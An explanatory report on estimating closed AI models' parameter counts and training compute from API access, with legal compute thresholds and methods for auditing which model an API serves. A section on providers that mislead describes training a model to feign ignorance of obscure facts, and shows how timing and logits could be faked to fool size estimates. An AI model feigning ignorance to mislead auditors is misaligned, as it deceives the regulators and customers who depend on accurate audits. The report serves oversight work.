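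Li's revised estimates of 2.1 and 2.0 trillion parameters are about a third too low if Musk was right, and both intervals contain 3 trillion. The test also gives the two models almost the same size, as Musk did. This is the best result so far for any method on a very large closed model. But Musk spoke about five months before the first version of the paper appeared, so the estimates weren't predictions. The intervals are also wide enough that containing 3 trillion is weak evidence of accuracy, since the one for Grok 3 runs from 642 billion to 6.6 trillion.

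The April scoring is again closer for Grok 4, at about 3 trillion parameters. Two models are too few to determine which scoring rule is better, particularly when one of the reference sizes comes from a remark to investors. But the two cases show how someone who already believed a rumour could find a defensible rule that supports it.

### Estimates with nothing to check them against

Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters has circulated widely since December 2024, but OpenAI has neither confirmed it nor published another figure. The best available check is to compare it with estimates based on different evidence.

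| Method | GPT-4o, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Price and speed | 200, possibly wrong by a factor of two |
| Knowledge test, revised formula | 390, with a 90% interval of 122 to 1,250 |
| Famous texts | At least 111, with a curve estimate of 139 |

Any size between 122 billion and 400 billion parameters is consistent with all three estimates. Two of the methods don't rely on prices or chips, so this agreement is stronger evidence than another price-based estimate would be. It is still weak evidence, because a range that wide was likely to overlap with the others.

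Erdil also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Forecasts in this field rarely come with a probability. Grok 3, released in February 2025, would support the forecast if Musk's figure is right, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters, would count against it. Nobody can score the forecast properly while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold their models' sizes.

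### How a guess becomes a fact

The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 started as a leak. In June 2023 George Hotz, a programmer and company founder, said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The next month SemiAnalysis reported about 1.8 trillion, in 16 experts of about 111 billion each. The two reports give nearly the same total but describe different designs. They may have come from the same people, or from different people with partial knowledge.

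In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang could have known the number because Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, but he may have picked it up from the press, which had been repeating it for months. The number is probably about right, though OpenAI has never published it.

Later writers used the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 without repeating the doubt about it. Erdil based the GPT-4o estimate on it. Li's results tables list it in the same column as sizes that developers have published, although the text counts GPT-4 as a closed model whose size has to be estimated. A reader who saw all of these might think that several sources agreed, when they may all go back to one leak.

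If the leak is correct, the knowledge test underestimated GPT-4's size by a factor of about three, and the true size was only just inside the test's interval. But the leak may be wrong, in which case the error could be larger or smaller, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

In October 2023 *CodeFusion*, a paper by Singh, Cambronero and colleagues at Microsoft, included a table that listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters. Many readers took this for an accidental disclosure because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner. The authors soon withdrew the paper from the preprint server, explaining that they had no direct knowledge of the model's size and had taken the number from a news article without citing it.

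In December 2024 *MEDEC*, another paper with Microsoft authors, gave ChatGPT about 175 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the earlier paper. *MEDEC*, by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, tests how well models find errors in clinical notes. It also listed GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion, which equals Hotz's eight times 220 billion, and GPT-4o at 200 billion, the figure Erdil had published 13 days earlier. It listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 175 billion, less than half of Erdil's 400 billion.

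*MEDEC* stated that most of its model sizes were estimates, included to give context for the results, but news sites and social media accounts presented them as a leak. The two papers show why an author's employer is poor evidence of inside knowledge. Few of Microsoft's many thousands of researchers have any reason to know how large OpenAI's models are.

Anyone who looks only for the estimate nearest to a rumour will probably find one. The 2026 methods, for example, give some support to both figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nikolić's curve puts the model at 17 billion parameters, close to *CodeFusion*'s figure, while Li's formula puts it at 245 billion, with an interval that includes *MEDEC*'s 175 billion.

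Even an accurate leak can be useless for scoring an estimate if it may describe a different model. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to run Siri on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. That size falls inside Li's interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which starts at 943 billion and is centred at 3 trillion, but the report did not establish that the custom model matched any Gemini model sold through the public API.

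### Which sizes become known

The models whose sizes become public are not a random sample of closed models. OpenAI confirmed details of ada and babbage after it retired them. Many Chinese developers publish sizes because they release the weights, and xAI's figures come from an executive who was promoting an even larger model. These cases are weak evidence of how well the methods work on a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

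Estimates for models in the same family also seem to have similar errors, but this pattern helps only if the developer has published some sizes. Li's revised results give estimates for five more Chinese models but list no published sizes for them. The next table compares these five with related models of known size.

| Model listed without a size | Estimate | Related models of known size | Their scores |
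|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 1.0 trillion | GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | 1.8, 1.5 |
| Step-3.7 Flash (StepFun) | 471 billion | Step-3.5 Flash | 2.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 313 billion | MiniMax M1, M2.7 | 0.04, 0.5 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.4 trillion | MiMo-V2-Flash, MiMo-V2-Pro | 1.1, 0.3 |
| Hy3 Preview (Tencent) | 1.4 trillion | Hunyuan-A13B | 0.08 |

GLM-5.2 answered 72.2% of the test correctly, almost the same as the 754-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 with reasoning off, so a size near 754 billion is a better guess than the formula's 1.0 trillion. The scores for Z.ai and StepFun are all above 1, so their newer models are probably smaller than estimated, while MiniMax M3 is probably larger than estimated. The formula overestimated one of Xiaomi's two models and underestimated the other. Hunyuan-A13B is too small, and its size was too badly underestimated, to be a useful guide to Hy3 Preview.

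Li's formula gives 106 billion parameters for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is close to the actual count. But OpenAI built that model to be small enough for others to run, so it may have little in common with GPT-5.5.

Anthropic has released no open models, so nobody can directly measure the knowledge test's error for Claude models. There is reason to expect a large error, because these models are the most likely to decline questions they could answer. When they failed a question in the three hardest tiers, they gave a wrong answer only 11% of the time on average and otherwise declined. GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in 98% of such cases.

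## How far can black-box access support an estimate of training compute?

Some laws tie a developer's duties to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. APIs don't report it, so an outsider has to calculate it from the model's size and the amount of text the developer trained it on.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual rule covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

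training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure, calculated in the same way.

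A model's size is a poor predictor of how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI's compute figures for the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters imply about 15 trillion training tokens for each. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and under 40 for the largest. Someone who estimated the smallest model's training compute from its size and the largest model's ratio would underestimate it almost 50-fold.

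### Compute that size doesn't show

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training much more worthwhile. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Two such increases would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, and the formula would then miss half the total, even though the parameter count would not have changed.

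A developer can also train a small model on text generated by a larger one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training compute should then count towards the smaller one's. API access can't show whether a model was trained this way. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evidence is a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

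The released model's size also doesn't reflect the compute used for experiments and discarded runs. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. It bases the second claim on projections that OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### How the errors combine

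Suppose an outsider estimates that a model has 100 billion active parameters and that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the first number is known within a factor of 2 and the second within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the combined factor is

exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 3.7.

The range is then about 5 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both errors were at their limits in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 6.

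If the outsider derives the token count from the model's size, using a typical number of tokens per parameter, the errors in size and token count are not independent. A factor-of-2 error in size then becomes a factor of 4 in compute, and with a factor of 3 for the tokens-per-parameter ratio, the combined factor is about 5.9.

A factor of 2 is also an optimistic uncertainty for the active parameter count of a leading closed model. Li's knowledge test puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion total parameters, within a factor of 3.2. The large open mixture-of-experts models of 2026 have roughly 10 to 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, and the middle of that range gives GPT-5.5 about 260 billion active parameters. With an assumed 30 trillion training tokens, within a factor of 3, the estimated training compute is 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of about 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

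### The legal lines

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Both thresholds could change, since the European Commission can amend the Act's threshold and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

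The Act's recitals count compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as pretraining, and SB 53 also includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The table shows how many active parameters a model needs to reach each line through pretraining alone.

| Training tokens | Active parameters at 10²⁵ FLOP | Active parameters at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
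| 15 trillion | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 30 trillion | 56 billion | 556 billion |
| 60 trillion | 28 billion | 278 billion |

Kimi K3's exact active parameter count, 104 billion, is public, but it isn't enough to determine whether the model's training compute exceeds the EU threshold. The model would cross that threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens.

With an error factor of 3.7, an estimate must be above 3.7 × 10²⁵ or below 2.7 × 10²⁴ to establish which side of the EU threshold a model is on. For California's threshold, the limits are ten times higher. The example model's estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ puts it below California's threshold but doesn't settle whether it is above the EU's. Even the California result is uncertain, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data can only add to the total. If the model's compute is at the top of its estimated range, another 50% would take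 it past 10²⁶.

The range for GPT-5.5's training compute contains both lines. Few people would doubt that the true figure is above the lower one, but they would be judging from OpenAI's budget and chips, not from API measurements.

A black-box estimate could show that a small model's pretraining used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 8 billion active parameters would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach that amount, far more than any developer is likely to use at that size. An estimate could also identify a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP if the outsider had a good lower limit on its active parameters. None of the methods provides that limit, since speed and price give upper limits and recall gives evidence about total parameters.

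Forecasts based on chip memory don't fill this gap. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.8 is 650 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over California's threshold. But the forecaster derived the 650 billion from a guess about Anthropic's training compute, so using it to estimate that compute is circular.

### Epoch AI's estimates

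Epoch AI keeps the best-known public estimates of training compute. Around mid-2025, it counted 33 models that it estimated at over 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. The first model it estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

These estimates have wide error margins. Epoch AI labels a record "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30.

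For some closed models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, which any API customer could collect. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose training is public, then takes the median of the results. In a test on models of known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, but two of the seven individual results it lists fell on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen 2.5 72B instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include today's leading ones.

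Epoch AI's 2025 article says GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. GPT-4.5's compute is also unclear. An estimate from benchmark scores put it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis of spending, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved 40% of their official 16-bit speed, the total is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two methods put GPT-4.5 on opposite sides of California's threshold, so knowing that GPT-5 used less doesn't show which side GPT-5 is on.

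The hardware estimate, which uses no data from the API, deserves more weight here because it covers everything the chips did during the run, whatever the model's size.

### What the EU requires developers to disclose

EU regulators can get training compute figures from developers instead of estimating them. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters, the training compute and the training time, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will.

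These duties began in August 2025, though for models already on the market they apply only from August 2027. The Act's timetable gave the Commission enforcement powers from August 2026, including fines for supplying misleading information of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The documentation is confidential, so outsiders can't use it. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission's template requires only a broad size range, and the top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, but these don't have to include parameter counts or compute.

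### A provider that wants to mislead

A developer might want its model to look smaller to appear below a legal compute threshold, or larger to attract investors. No provider is known to have disguised a model's size, but each kind of evidence could be manipulated.

| Evidence | What the provider could do | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Pad the output with false dimensions | Up |
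| Time to first token | Delay some or all replies | Either way |
| Speed of decode | Slow the stream, or pay for faster service | Either way |
| Price | Charge more, or sell below cost | Either way |
| Recall | Refuse obscure questions | Down |
| Recall | Search the web without saying so | Up |

Making a model look larger is easier than making it look smaller, because padding and delays need almost no extra hardware. To make a model look smaller, a provider could speed up decoding by buying faster chips or running smaller batches, or lower the price and give up revenue. It could also make the hidden dimension look smaller by removing directions from the output layer, but the model's predictions would suffer.

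The time to first token is easier to manipulate. Ellis and colleagues infer depth from how steeply response time rises with prompt length, so a provider could make a model look shallower by delaying only short prompts, which would flatten the curve. Ellis and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's architecture requires protecting its timing as well as its logits.

Suppressed recall is the hardest to detect. A provider could train a model to say it doesn't know about minor researchers and small towns, and few customers would complain. An outsider could not distinguish this from ordinary caution, which already makes some Claude models look several times smaller than their predecessors. Refusals can only lower the size estimate, so if the model had no search tool, a high recall score is better evidence of a large model than a low score is of a small one.

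A provider could also recognise the test and treat it differently from other traffic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* discusses this for tests that repeat one short prompt, which a provider could defeat by storing the old answer and returning it after an update. The paper argues that this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

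### Checking which model is behind the API

Black-box access is much more useful for detecting that a model has changed, or is not the one the provider declared, than for estimating training compute. To detect either, an outsider only has to compare two sets of outputs, with no calibration against models of known size.

The most detailed comparison uses the space that a model's logits fill, which Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2024 as an output-space signature. An auditor can use it without knowing the prompt. The signature might also reveal LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA adds a small correction to the weights, which should alter the space in only a few directions. Finlayson and colleagues left the algorithm for detecting LoRA to future work.

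This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who collects enough outputs can work out the space and invent new outputs that lie in it. Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 sequel therefore uses the ellipsoid on which the outputs lie within that space. They took outputs from four open models and moved each model's outputs into the other models' spaces, in effect forging the first signature. Each model's own outputs were still closer to its ellipsoid than the moved outputs were, by several orders of magnitude, even when the moved outputs came from the preceding checkpoint of the same model.

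Collecting enough outputs to forge an ellipsoid is estimated to cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The computation that follows would be even harder. One suggestion is that a law could require developers to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the developer denied producing it, the third party could check whether it came from the developer's model. However, someone could exploit a loophole by saving genuine outputs and splicing them into a text the model never generated.

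Both signatures need log-probabilities for thousands of tokens, which the leading APIs no longer supply. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order of the tokens is enough to serve as a signature. A model's output layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orderings, and they prove that constructing another layer with the same set of possible orderings is NP-hard. In their test on Pythia-70M, after one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could not produce any of the 100 full rankings taken from the original.

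Token rankings also reveal a model's hidden dimension. In a table of full rankings, the singular values dropped sharply after the hidden dimension, as they do with logits. An API that returns only text can reveal rankings if it accepts a ban list, because an outsider can record the top token, ban it and ask again. A ban list therefore protects the hidden dimension less well than it seemed to in 2024, though reading one full ranking of Pythia's 50,304 tokens would take about that many queries.

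Finlayson and colleagues recommend that providers show only as many ranked tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, which is far more than the 20 tokens OpenAI returns. This would preserve the signature and protect the weights, but it would also reveal the hidden dimension.

### Cheaper checks for change

Detecting that a model has changed takes much less access than identifying it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and requests one token with its few visible log-probabilities. Identical requests give slightly different values because other requests in the batch and differences between machines affect the rounding. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and tests whether two sets of averages differ by more than chance would explain. On open models, it detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning,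 though LoRA changes were harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and two other hosts did not reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and a change by itself gives no information about training compute.

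For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. The method sends five such prompts three times each. With a fair tie, one prompt would produce three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five would do so only about once in 1,000 times.

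Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier group for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that it had caused one of these changes by redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The test detected the switch but did not measure the size of either model.

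However, they tested only cheap endpoints. The method also needs a temperature of zero and a visible first token. GPT-6 Astra allows no custom temperature and always reasons before it answers, so the method would not work on it without changes.

Checking a host's claim to serve a particular model is harder than detecting a change, because honest hosts run the same weights on different hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) presents an audit that allows for such differences. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest endpoints tested, from two model families, and detected a host that substituted another model in 10% of requests. That took a few hundred requests and cost cents, plus a few minutes on a GPU to score the answers locally. The scoring requires a copy of the declared model, so outsiders can audit hosts of open models this way. For a closed model, only the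 developer or someone it trusts with the weights could run the same check.
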